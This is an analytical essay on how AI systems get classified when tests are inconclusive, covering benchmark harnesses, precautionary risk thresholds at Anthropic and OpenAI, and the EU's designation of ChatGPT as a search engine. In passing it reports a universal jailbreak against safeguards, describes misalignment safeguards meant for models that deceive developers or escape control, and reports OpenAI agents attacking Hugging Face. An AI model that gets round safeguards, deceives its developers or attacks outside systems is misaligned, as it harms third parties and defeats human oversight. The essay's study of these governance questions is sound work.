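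If memory belongs to the system, tools might too. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra built a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5, which otherwise scored 30.2 percent, cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built. Most people would stop crediting the model alone somewhere between a memory of earlier moves and a purpose-built program that plays the game, but no fact about Astra determines where. The same difficulty arose for ChatGPT, whose resemblance to a search engine depends on whether its search function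 is on.

ARC Prize now reports both results and labels the harness for each. Without the label, readers can easily compare scores from different harnesses. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

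### Where to put the cut-off

ARC Prize set its cut-off in advance. An AI system beats the benchmark if, on private games it has never seen, it matches or exceeds human action efficiency on average. To measure human efficiency, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level of a game is the median number of actions among the players who completed it.

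Only players who finish a level affect its baseline, so "human level" here is more demanding than it sounds. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games. If "human level" means an average person's score, Astra may already exceed it at 62.7 percent, but it falls well short of ARC Prize's standard. The comparison is rough because Astra's score comes from a private set that ARC Prize considers easier than the public one.

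With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize accepts that, by its own measure, the model has surpassed human parity. But it says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and goals, and ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

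This position is consistent, though it may look like moving the goalposts. ARC Prize treats the benchmark as something an AGI should be able to solve, so a system that fails does not qualify, while one that passes might still lack other abilities. Astra has not yet passed on the Standard harness. It has passed on the Provider Adapter, and OpenAI's launch announcement correctly describes the 99.9 percent score on that harness as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. But passing was never sufficient, because a test of this kind can only rule systems out.

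METR's choice of a 50 percent success rate is also a cut-off, and other cut-offs would suit other purposes. METR (2026), a January post by a main author of the time-horizon paper, notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. But METR cannot estimate a 99 percent horizon with its present tasks, because it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

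Measurement error makes any cut-off harder to apply. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a law imposed duties on models with a horizon above eight hours, nobody could say with confidence whether it covered Opus 4.5. Choices about the human data add to the uncertainty. For example, using the arithmetic mean of the human times would raise the averages by about 25 percent. METR's author thinks such choices matter little for the long-run trend across models, which the metric was mainly meant to track. They matter more for classifying a single model.

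### One concept or several

The American physicist Percy Bridgman would have said that ARC Prize's two harnesses measure two different things. Hasok Chang's *Operationalism* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, links this view to Bridgman's work at pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him had reached. All the existing gauges broke down at those pressures, so he had to invent new ways of measuring them, which made him wonder what "pressure" meant where no method of measuring it existed.

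In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", meaning the operations used to measure it. This view became known as operationalism. His main example was length. People measure a table with a ruler, but they measure the distance to the moon by timing light's round trip. Bridgman thought these were, strictly, two concepts and should have two names. He allowed scientists to keep a single name as a practical convenience if the two methods gave the same numbers wherever both applied.

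ARC Prize partly follows Bridgman's advice when it says that its harnesses are for answering different questions and reports their results separately. On Bridgman's view, METR's three figures for Sol would also measure three different concepts that share the name "time horizon". They don't even meet his condition for sharing a name, because they differ for the same runs.

The standard objection, which Chang credits above all to the philosopher Carl Hempel, is that this would multiply concepts endlessly. Every new thermometer would define a new kind of temperature, and scientists would lose the simple, unified account of nature they seek. For AI, every change of prompt, harness or spending limit would create a new ability, and nobody could say that one model was more capable than another unless the same people had tested both in the same way. Donald Gillies adds that if a procedure defines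 a concept, it makes no sense to ask whether the procedure is valid. METR could not then doubt the 270-hour figure, because it would be Sol's time horizon under that scoring rule.

Chang agrees that a concept means more than the way it is measured, and notes that Bridgman later admitted he had gone too far. But he thinks Bridgman's caution is still useful when people extend a concept to cases where the old methods fail. His example is Josiah Wedgwood, an eighteenth-century potter whose kilns were too hot for any thermometer. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks at high temperatures and based a new temperature scale on this shrinkage. To connect it with the Fahrenheit scale, he used the expansion of silver, which he could measure at the top of the mercury thermometer's range and at the bottom of his own. He calculated that his air-furnace reached 21,877°F.

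The chemist John Frederic Daniell disputed some of Wedgwood's figures without relying on a better thermometer. Anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it becomes bright red, so its melting point could not be four and a half times as high as red heat, as Wedgwood's scale implied. Chang argues that heating, melting and cooling connected everyday temperatures with the temperature of a kiln before anyone could measure both on one scale. People can therefore extend a concept without splitting it into separate concepts if they build such connections and check them against each other.

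METR's treatment of Sol resembles Daniell's argument. METR's tasks measure horizons reliably only up to about 16 hours, and it had no better way to measure longer ones. It doubted that Sol was far ahead of other models because the rest of the evidence suggested otherwise. That evidence was weaker than Daniell's, since OpenAI supplied the other benchmark scores and a past trend may not continue. But METR still did more than report its test result, which it could do only because it takes "capability" to mean more than the result of one test.

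### Whether the test measures what it is named after

If a concept means more than the result of a test, one can ask how well the test measures the concept. Psychologists call this the test's construct validity. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for psychological tests, which are meant to measure things nobody can check directly, such as personality.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics benchmarks to explain two of the main criteria. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, which is called convergent validity. The scores should also be less closely related to scores for other abilities, which is called discriminant validity. If scores on a mathematics benchmark correlated as strongly with reading scores as with scores on other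 mathematics benchmarks, the benchmark might be measuring general ability, or just reading.

Bean and colleagues examined how well language-model benchmarks meet standards of this kind. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. Human reviewers kept 445. Twenty-nine experts answered 21 questions about each benchmark, including how its developers defined the construct, chose the tasks and scored the answers.

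They found weaknesses in nearly every article. About 78 percent defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, especially for alignment benchmarks, which test for qualities such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12 percent took all their material from easily available datasets, and another 27 percent took some of it from them. Only 53 percent of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 35 percent compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities. 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so for most benchmarks a reader could not tell whether a small lead was real.

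The review leaves out benchmarks that companies and other organisations release without submitting them to these conferences, so its percentages may not hold for tests like METR's or ARC Prize's. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often. When two of them independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Classifying a definition as "contested" or a task as "real-world" also involves borderline cases, but the more basic failings, such as missing statistics, are fairly easy to recognise.

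A second test may not help much with a borderline system, even if both tests are good. Tests that emphasise different features of a category can give conflicting results for such a system, even if their results for earlier systems were consistent. Astra raised the best ARC-AGI-3 score by a large margin, but TNW reports that it initially scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. The firm released a harder version of the index the next day, so the tie may partly reflect a test that had become too easy. If the disagreement had persisted, averaging the two scores would have required deciding how much each should count towards "intelligence".

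## Classifying as a precaution when the tests do not decide

A developer whose test results are inconclusive still has to decide whether to release the model and with what protections. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have often handled such cases by treating a model as though it has crossed a danger threshold if they cannot rule that out.

Both companies publish frameworks that tie protections to thresholds. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protections for any model that had reached a threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it.

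Classifying a model as a precaution shifts the burden of proof. Suppose the threshold is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Under an ordinary rule, the protections apply once somebody shows that the model can do this, while under the precautionary rule they apply until somebody shows that it can't. Both rules use the same threshold and differ only in how they treat models whose abilities are uncertain. A developer could cover the same models by lowering the threshold, say to a good score on a biology exam, but later evidence that a model was harmless would then not lift the protections, because the model would still have the good score. The EU's compute threshold also puts the burden on the provider, but a set amount of compute triggers it, whereas the developer's own doubt triggers the precautionary rule.

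### How much doubt is enough

No test can reduce the probability of danger to zero, so "cannot rule out", taken literally, would put every model over the threshold. In practice, the developers do rule things out. Anthropic, for example, ruled out the need for even stronger protections for the same model it applied the precaution to. The developers must therefore be using some cut-off, although they don't publish one.

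Decision theory gives a simple formula for where it should be. Let p be the probability that the model really belongs in the category. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, in which the developer restricts a model that didn't need it, and M the cost of a miss, in which the developer releases a dangerous model without the protections. Treating the model as in the category has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if the model is harmless. Treating it as outside has an expected cost of p × M. Precaution is cheaper when

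(1 − p) × F < p × M, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for classifying a model as a precaution is a 1/21 chance, or about 4.8 percent, that it belongs in the category. If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50 percent. For a model with a 10 percent chance of belonging, classifying it has an expected harm of 0.9 units, where one unit is the harm of a false alarm. Leaving it out has an expected harm of 2 units in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Two developers with identical evidence could therefore correctly reach opposite decisions because they weigh the errors differently.

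The formula assumes that the protections work. If they prevent only half the harm from a dangerous model, they are worth half as much, and the cut-off in the first case rises to 1/11, or about 9 percent. In practice, safeguards can be bypassed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting round the safeguards. The jailbreak worked on about 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests when the testers could try each one up to 200 times.

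False alarms also do more harm than it may seem. OpenAI tested the monitor that watches for dangerous cybersecurity requests on deliberately difficult examples, and only 24 percent of the model responses it flagged should have been flagged. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to catch more of the dangerous responses. If the monitor was never necessary for the model, it interrupts legitimate work for no benefit.

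Vague definitions create another difficulty. OpenAI's threshold for "High" cybersecurity capability refers to attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A developer might know exactly which targets a model can break into and still not know whether they are hardened enough to count. In that case, there is no hidden fact behind p, the probability that the model meets the threshold, so the developer has to ask directly how much harm the model could do.

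### What the developers decided

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) measures, which aim to stop people from using a model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or from stealing the model. It had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. Anthropic wrote in its report on the decision that Opus 4 did so much better on key evaluations that the company "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". The company had not determined that Opus 4 needed the measures, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model didn't.

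Two months later, OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In the *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI said it would "treat this launch as High" in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, found that the agent performed much like earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests, yet it was the first product OpenAI classified this way. Perhaps OpenAI thought the agent's tools made it more dangerous than its scores indicated. A false alarm also does less harm to a developer that has its safeguards ready, so by the formula above that developer should accept a lower cut-off.

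The reasoning is clearest for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026 and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each one required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale it up or avoid detection. It chose a benchmark for each skill. If a model fails any of them, it lacks a skill that a severe attack requires, so OpenAI can rule out a High classification. A model that passes all three may still be unable to carry out such an attack, because the benchmarks leave out conditions such as active defenders and messy real networks.

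GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, so they could no longer exclude it. In simulated networks it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, against 8 for its predecessor, though a scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded just once in 16 attempts. Its score on the consistency benchmark was only slightly higher, at 90 percent against 87. But the model solved none of the challenges in the security firm Irregular's own test of multi-stage attacks.

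Like ARC-AGI-3, these tests can rule a system out, but passing them does not show that it qualifies. ARC Prize withheld the name "AGI" from GPT-6 Astra after it passed, while OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High after it passed. Both decisions are reasonable, because withholding the name "AGI" for too long does little damage, while withholding safeguards could do a lot.

OpenAI's classification of Astra also began as a precaution and later became a finding. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" capability in Astra, the level above High. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing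 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred only to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, OpenAI had written in *Path to Astra* (2026), "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold".

The threshold was the same on all three dates, but the evidence changed. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. OpenAI still had to use some judgement, because one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems. But these results are much stronger evidence than a failure to rule the capability out.

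In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its "CB-2" threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It is hard to see how Anthropic could have answered yes if it had asked, as it did with Opus 4, whether the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

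Anthropic took many of the precautions without classifying the model as CB-2. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company deliberately launched Fable 5, a related model, with almost all biology queries blocked. This protects against harm if the classification was too low, but it can also keep a student from getting an answer about enzymes. In September, Anthropic again placed the next version, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2 "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1.

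### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Treating a model as above a risk threshold does not settle which protections it needs if the framework is unclear about them. Days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of leaving out safeguards that its framework required. The accusation mattered legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

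The missing safeguards were those against misalignment, which protect against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the risks of High cybersecurity capability in one column and lists the required safeguards in the next. The safeguards column requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risks column, however, describes a model that escapes OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

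OpenAI argued that the safeguards exist to deal with that risk, so a model needs them only if it has both abilities. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that the company's internal experts agreed. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to make its intended meaning clearer. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quotes a spokesperson who was "confident in our compliance".

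The critics thought the text was clear enough. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for autonomous work. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

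On the wording alone, the critics have the better case. The long-range autonomy entry in a second table of the framework requires a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is High in any tracked category. OpenAI could reply that the entry concerns only models with such autonomy, but the framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments such a report can include. That suggests OpenAI should have argued in a report that its model lacked this autonomy, rather than using that as a reason to skip the report. Still, an outside reader was unsure about the rule even before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarised it as "probably" requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

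OpenAI also used two burdens of proof for the same model. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" of that ability. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for autonomy, and its cybersecurity results suggested that the ability was improving. If OpenAI had applied the precautionary rule to both questions, the model would probably have needed the safeguards on either reading of the framework. OpenAI might answer that a disaster would also require a model inclined to misbehave, and that its internal monitoring suggested this one was not.

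The question came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports that outside experts questioned whether the company had complied with the same requirement. The attack makes the risk that the safeguards were meant to address look much less remote, though it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

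### Who decides, and what the label means

In all these cases the developer classified its own product. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which senior leadership can reject. A committee of the board oversees the process. Government testers in the US and Britain examined GPT-5.3-Codex but did not choose its level.

The cost formula shows why this matters even if everyone involved is honest. A false alarm loses the developer sales and time, whereas most of the harm from a miss falls on other people. Suppose again that a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, but the developer bears only a tenth of the harm from a miss. For the developer, a miss is then only twice as bad as a false alarm, and the cut-off rises from 4.8 percent to 33 percent. OpenAI's delays to Astra suggest that it is not quite this selfish. Developers also know their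 models best and can act before release, which regulators often cannot. But outsiders have trouble checking a decision to leave a model below the line. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that Anthropic's decision depended mostly on the model's failure to give expert-level ideas and judgement in exercises with human testers, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

People can also mistake a precautionary label for a finding. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent's High level "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, but OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence of this. Developers blur the difference too. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it the first model that "hits" High in cybersecurity, while OpenAI said in its announcement that it lacked "definitive evidence" that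 the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic merely treats as if it had. The protections are the same, but in the second case Anthropic can withdraw them without having to rebut any evidence of danger. Developers could avoid much of the confusion by always stating the level whose protections they apply separately from the level they have established that the model has reached. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, which makes sense only to readers who know that the applied and established levels can differ.

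The difference is easiest to lose when a label passes from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card treats that model's reasoning version as High in biology "similarly to ChatGPT agent" and repeats the caveat about evidence. By February 2026, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "as we did for other models in the GPT-5 series", without repeating the caveat about biology.

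## Deciding by earlier cases and published examples

When OpenAI classified GPT-5 "similarly to ChatGPT agent", it settled a new case by pointing to an old one. Lawyers call the old case a precedent. People expect later decisions to follow it or to distinguish it, which means showing that the new case differs in a way that matters. This reasoning can start without a definition or a test, but it requires decided cases and a view about which similarities count.

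### How a category grows

Edward Levi, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described the process in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). A judge sees that a new case resembles an earlier one, states the rule the earlier case seems to contain, and applies that rule to the new case. The category can change at the second step, because the later judge decides what rule the earlier case stood for and may state it differently than the earlier judge did.

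One of Levi's illustrations is the law on defective products. In the nineteenth century, a careless manufacturer was usually liable only to its direct customers, so someone who bought the product from a shop could not sue it. In *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), New York's highest court made an exception. A dealer had sold a jar of belladonna, a poison, labelled as extract of dandelion, and the jar passed through other sellers before a woman took some and fell ill. The court held the dealer responsible because a mislabelled poison puts life in imminent danger. Lawyers began to ask whether other products were "inherently dangerous" too.

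The same court declined to extend the poison precedent to the balance wheel of a circular saw in 1870 and a steam boiler in 1873, but extended it to a painter's scaffold in 1882 and a restaurant's coffee urn in 1909. Unlike poison, a scaffold or a coffee urn is dangerous only if it is badly made. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a car's wooden wheel collapsed and the owner, who had bought the car from a dealer, was injured. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held Buick liable, reasoning that anything is a "thing of danger" if it is reasonably certain to endanger life when negligently made. The dissenting judge relied on an English case of 1842, in which the injured driver of a defective mail coach could not sue the man who had agreed to maintain it. Cardozo thought that precedents "drawn from the days of travel by stage coach" did not fit modern travel.

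Levi saw three stages in this history. Courts build up a concept by comparing cases, then treat it as more or less fixed while they sort new cases into it, and finally abandon it when it has stretched to cover so many different cases that the word no longer helps. After *MacPherson*, a court could ask whether the maker should have foreseen the danger, and had little reason to ask whether a car belongs in the same category as poisons. Levi considered this kind of change a strength, because it lets a society deal with new things without first agreeing on a definition.

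### The reason model

Levi explains how a category can change, but he says less about what stops judges from deciding as they please. The usual answer is that a precedent lays down a rule. On that view, a lower court rewrites a higher court's rule whenever it distinguishes the decision by adding an exception. This is puzzling, because lower courts routinely distinguish higher courts' decisions although they have no power to overrule them.

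The legal philosopher Grant Lamond proposed a different answer in "Do Precedents Create Rules?" (2005). He argued that a precedent is a judgment that certain considerations justified the result despite everything that counted against it in that case. Later courts must treat the judgment as correct on its facts, but they may decide differently when the facts differ. The philosopher John Horty later turned this idea into a formal theory, usually called the reason model.

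Horty describes each case by its factors, the facts that favour one side or the other. Let *A* be the factors that the decision-maker gives as the reason for the result, and let *B* be all the factors on the losing side. The decision ranks *A* above *B*, and therefore above any part of *B*, and later decisions must not reverse that ranking. So a new case must come out the same way if it has all the factors in *A* and no opposing factors outside *B*. If part of *A* is missing, or if there is a new opposing factor, the precedent does not bind the decision-maker, and her decision adds a new ranking.

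In *Thomas v. Winchester*, the court ranked the danger to life above the fact that the victim was not the dealer's customer. In the later saw wheel case, according to Cardozo's summary years afterwards, the maker had pointed out the defect to a buyer who wanted something cheap. The warning was a new factor in the maker's favour, so the court could refuse to hold the maker liable without contradicting its earlier decision.

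### The designation of ChatGPT

The European Commission's classification of ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 is likely to be the precedent for other chatbots. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the full definition in Article 3(j) of the Digital Services Act (DSA). A search engine must be an "intermediary service" that takes queries on any subject, searches "in principle, all websites" or all those in one language, and returns results, in any format, in which people can find information related to what they asked for.

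ChatGPT search exceeds the DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly EU users. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI reported about 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page now lists 185.6 million for the six months to September.

The Commission had few earlier cases to follow, since only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were already in the category (PPC Land, 2026). In 2025 a Commission spokesman said that officials had to analyse language models on a "case-by-case basis" (GDN Online). However, Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the Commission, and OpenAI in its transparency reports, had treated ChatGPT as subject to the ordinary duties of search engines since 2024. The designation therefore added the heavier duties to a classification that both sides already used.

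The European Commission's public explanation of how it classified ChatGPT is very short. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* says that ChatGPT can respond to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is "hence" a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The same announcement classifies Reddit and Roblox as platforms because their users can disseminate third-party content to the public.

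The case for the label is that ChatGPT takes queries on any subject, can search the open web, and returns information from what it finds, often with links.

The most serious objection to the label is that an "intermediary" passes on or stores material that other people provide, while ChatGPT writes its own answers. The Next Web's *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026) cites João Pedro Quintais, a law professor who describes ChatGPT as part search engine, part platform and part something closer to a publisher. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that ChatGPT also stores its users' prompts at their request, which would make it a "hosting service", one of the DSA's types of intermediary. This reply seems a little strained, because people who type a question mostly want an answer, and storage is a by-product. But the same is true of Google, which plainly counts as an intermediary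 under the act.

Two other facts count against the label. ChatGPT answers many prompts without searching, and it relies partly on other companies' search indexes.

The Commission could have compared ChatGPT with Reddit instead of Google. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is partly a platform, since paying users can build custom versions of it and offer them to the public. But a "safe harbour" protects platforms from liability for what their users upload. The Next Web points out that calling a chatbot a platform could imply that its output is somebody else's content, which OpenAI merely hosts. The choice of precedent can therefore affect questions the decision-maker did not set out to answer, such as who is liable for a chatbot's output.

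### One part of a service or all of it

A service can be placed in a category because of one of its parts. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated as a platform because of its social-networking component, not its messaging. PPC Land mentions a similar case from January 2026, when the Commission designated WhatsApp because its broadcasting feature, Channels, had 51.7 million users.

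These cases support designating ChatGPT for its search function even if people mostly use it for something else. They are less helpful for classifying the rest of the service. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that a request to name the candidates in a local election should now fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, objected that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine". She was concerned about emotional dependency and manipulative design, which arise mainly in conversation.

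Vermeulen and Lemoine think the act may still cover the conversations, which the search label seems to leave out. Under that label, OpenAI has to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and the chat function could be one of those.

The comparison with Snapchat is also weaker than it looks, because Snapchat's users choose between posting publicly and sending a message. In ChatGPT, searches usually start automatically, so a single conversation can move in and out of the search function several times without the user doing anything different.

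### Court challenges and other laws

A company can ask the EU's General Court to annul a designation, as Amazon and Zalando have done. The most recent judgment concerns Stripchat, an adult website. Its owner reported 31 million monthly users in 2023, after removing the 49 percent of visitors who it said had left after viewing one page. The Commission refused the deduction because it thought the underlying figures already excluded most such visitors, and it arrived at 62 million.

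On 14 October 2026, the court held that the Commission could do this if it gave sufficient reasons, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). The owner later revised its figure to 37 million, still below the threshold. PYMNTS's *Stripchat Loses EU Court Fight Over Digital Services Act Classification* reports that the revision did not help, because the Commission could rely on the information it had when it decided.

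OpenAI would gain little by disputing the count, since its latest figure is more than four times the threshold. It would have to challenge the reading of Article 3(j). Verfassungsblog noted in February 2026 that no court had yet interpreted that article for generative AI. If a court annulled the designation on this ground, it would no longer be a precedent for other chatbots either.

Other companies are likely to treat the decision as a guide. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* expects providers of any AI assistant with live web search to read it closely. Being classified as a search engine can also be an advantage. Under the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law on competition, the Commission decided in July that Google must share search data with rivals, including AI services that have a search function. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that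 Google has appealed. A chatbot company therefore has a reason to call itself a search engine when it wants Google's data and to deny it when it wants to avoid the DSA's duties. The two laws may use the term differently, but a company that argued both ways would have to explain the difference.

### Two invented chatbots

The reason model can show how far the ChatGPT decision would bind the Commission in later cases. The following reading is only an illustration, because the Commission did not present its decision in terms of factors and Article 3(j) remains the law regardless of precedent. The Commission is also less strictly bound by its past decisions than a common-law court. Still, the EU principle of equal treatment requires it to treat comparable cases alike unless it can justify a difference.

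Suppose the Commission's reason was that ChatGPT takes queries on any subject and can search the web. Now consider two hypothetical chatbots, Scout and Hermit. Scout searches the web before every answer, while Hermit answers only from its training, without web access.

| Factor | ChatGPT | Scout | Hermit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For:** takes queries on any subject | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **For:** can search the web | Yes | Yes | No |
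| **Against:** writes its own answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Against:** uses other companies' indexes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Against:** answers many prompts without searching | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Against:** cannot search at all | No | No | Yes |

Scout has both factors that led the Commission to classify ChatGPT as a search engine, and every objection to classifying Scout that way also applied to ChatGPT. The Commission has already ranked the two factors together above those objections, so it must classify Scout as a search engine too. If it refused because Scout writes its own answers, it would reverse that ranking.

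The ChatGPT decision rested on two factors, and Hermit lacks one of them, the ability to search, so the precedent does not apply. The Commission could exclude Hermit for that reason. It could also include Hermit because it answers questions on any subject, which would go further than the ChatGPT decision without contradicting it. The wording of Article 3(j) favours exclusion because Hermit's users are not searching any websites, but Lorente and Gardhouse would include Hermit.

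If Scout were changed slightly so that it never showed its sources, the Commission would be free again. It could cite a new factor against the label, that people cannot find the pages Scout's answers came from. This might not be a good enough reason, given the words "any format", but the reason model includes no test of how good a new reason is. Almost every new AI system has some feature that earlier ones lacked, so a decision-maker who wants to avoid a precedent can usually do so.

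Some factors are also matters of degree. If the Commission accepted the reported figure that ChatGPT searches on 46 percent of queries, its decision would support including a similar chatbot that searches on 60 percent, but would not settle whether to include one that searches on 5 percent. If it later excluded a chatbot that searches on 3 percent, the range between 3 and 46 percent would remain open. Precedents can thus narrow a vague boundary from both sides without anyone choosing a number in advance.

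This assumes that people know the reason for the designation. The Commission had not published the full text when The Next Web wrote about the designation on 4 September. If the reason also included how many people use ChatGPT in place of Google, for example, the precedent would bind the Commission in Scout's case only if people used Scout that way too.

### Examples published in advance

Regulators can publish invented cases and say how they would decide them, so that companies can compare their products with the examples before a real case arises. A recital in the EU's AI Act, which Lorente and Gardhouse quote, did this for chatbots two years before the ChatGPT decision. It says that AI systems may be used to provide online search engines. Its example, which describes ChatGPT search quite well, is a chatbot that searches in principle all websites and combines what it finds into a single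 answer.

The AI Act uses the method more systematically for "high-risk" AI systems, whose providers must, for example, manage risks and arrange human oversight. Article 6 requires the Commission to issue guidelines with a comprehensive list of practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Their household examples include smart-home devices, most of which the draft does not classify as high-risk, and software that optimises a gas appliance.

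One way for a system to be high-risk is to meet two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU product laws, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. When the draft appeared, the act counted a part as a safety component if it performed a safety function or its failure would endanger people or property. Gas appliances need an outside assessment, so whether a boiler optimiser is high-risk depends mainly on what happens when it fails. The software is a safety component if a fault could make the boiler produce carbon monoxide, but it probably isn't if a fault could only waste fuel because a separate device controls the flame safely. A smart light bulb normally meets neither condition.

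Invented examples have some advantages over real precedents. Drafters can change one fact at a time, as with the two boilers, to show readers which fact makes the difference. They can give an example on each side of the line, whereas a regulator that deals only with real cases might include ten systems before it excludes one. They can also correct a bad example in a draft before anyone has relied on it, as the Commission did with its guidelines on general-purpose models.

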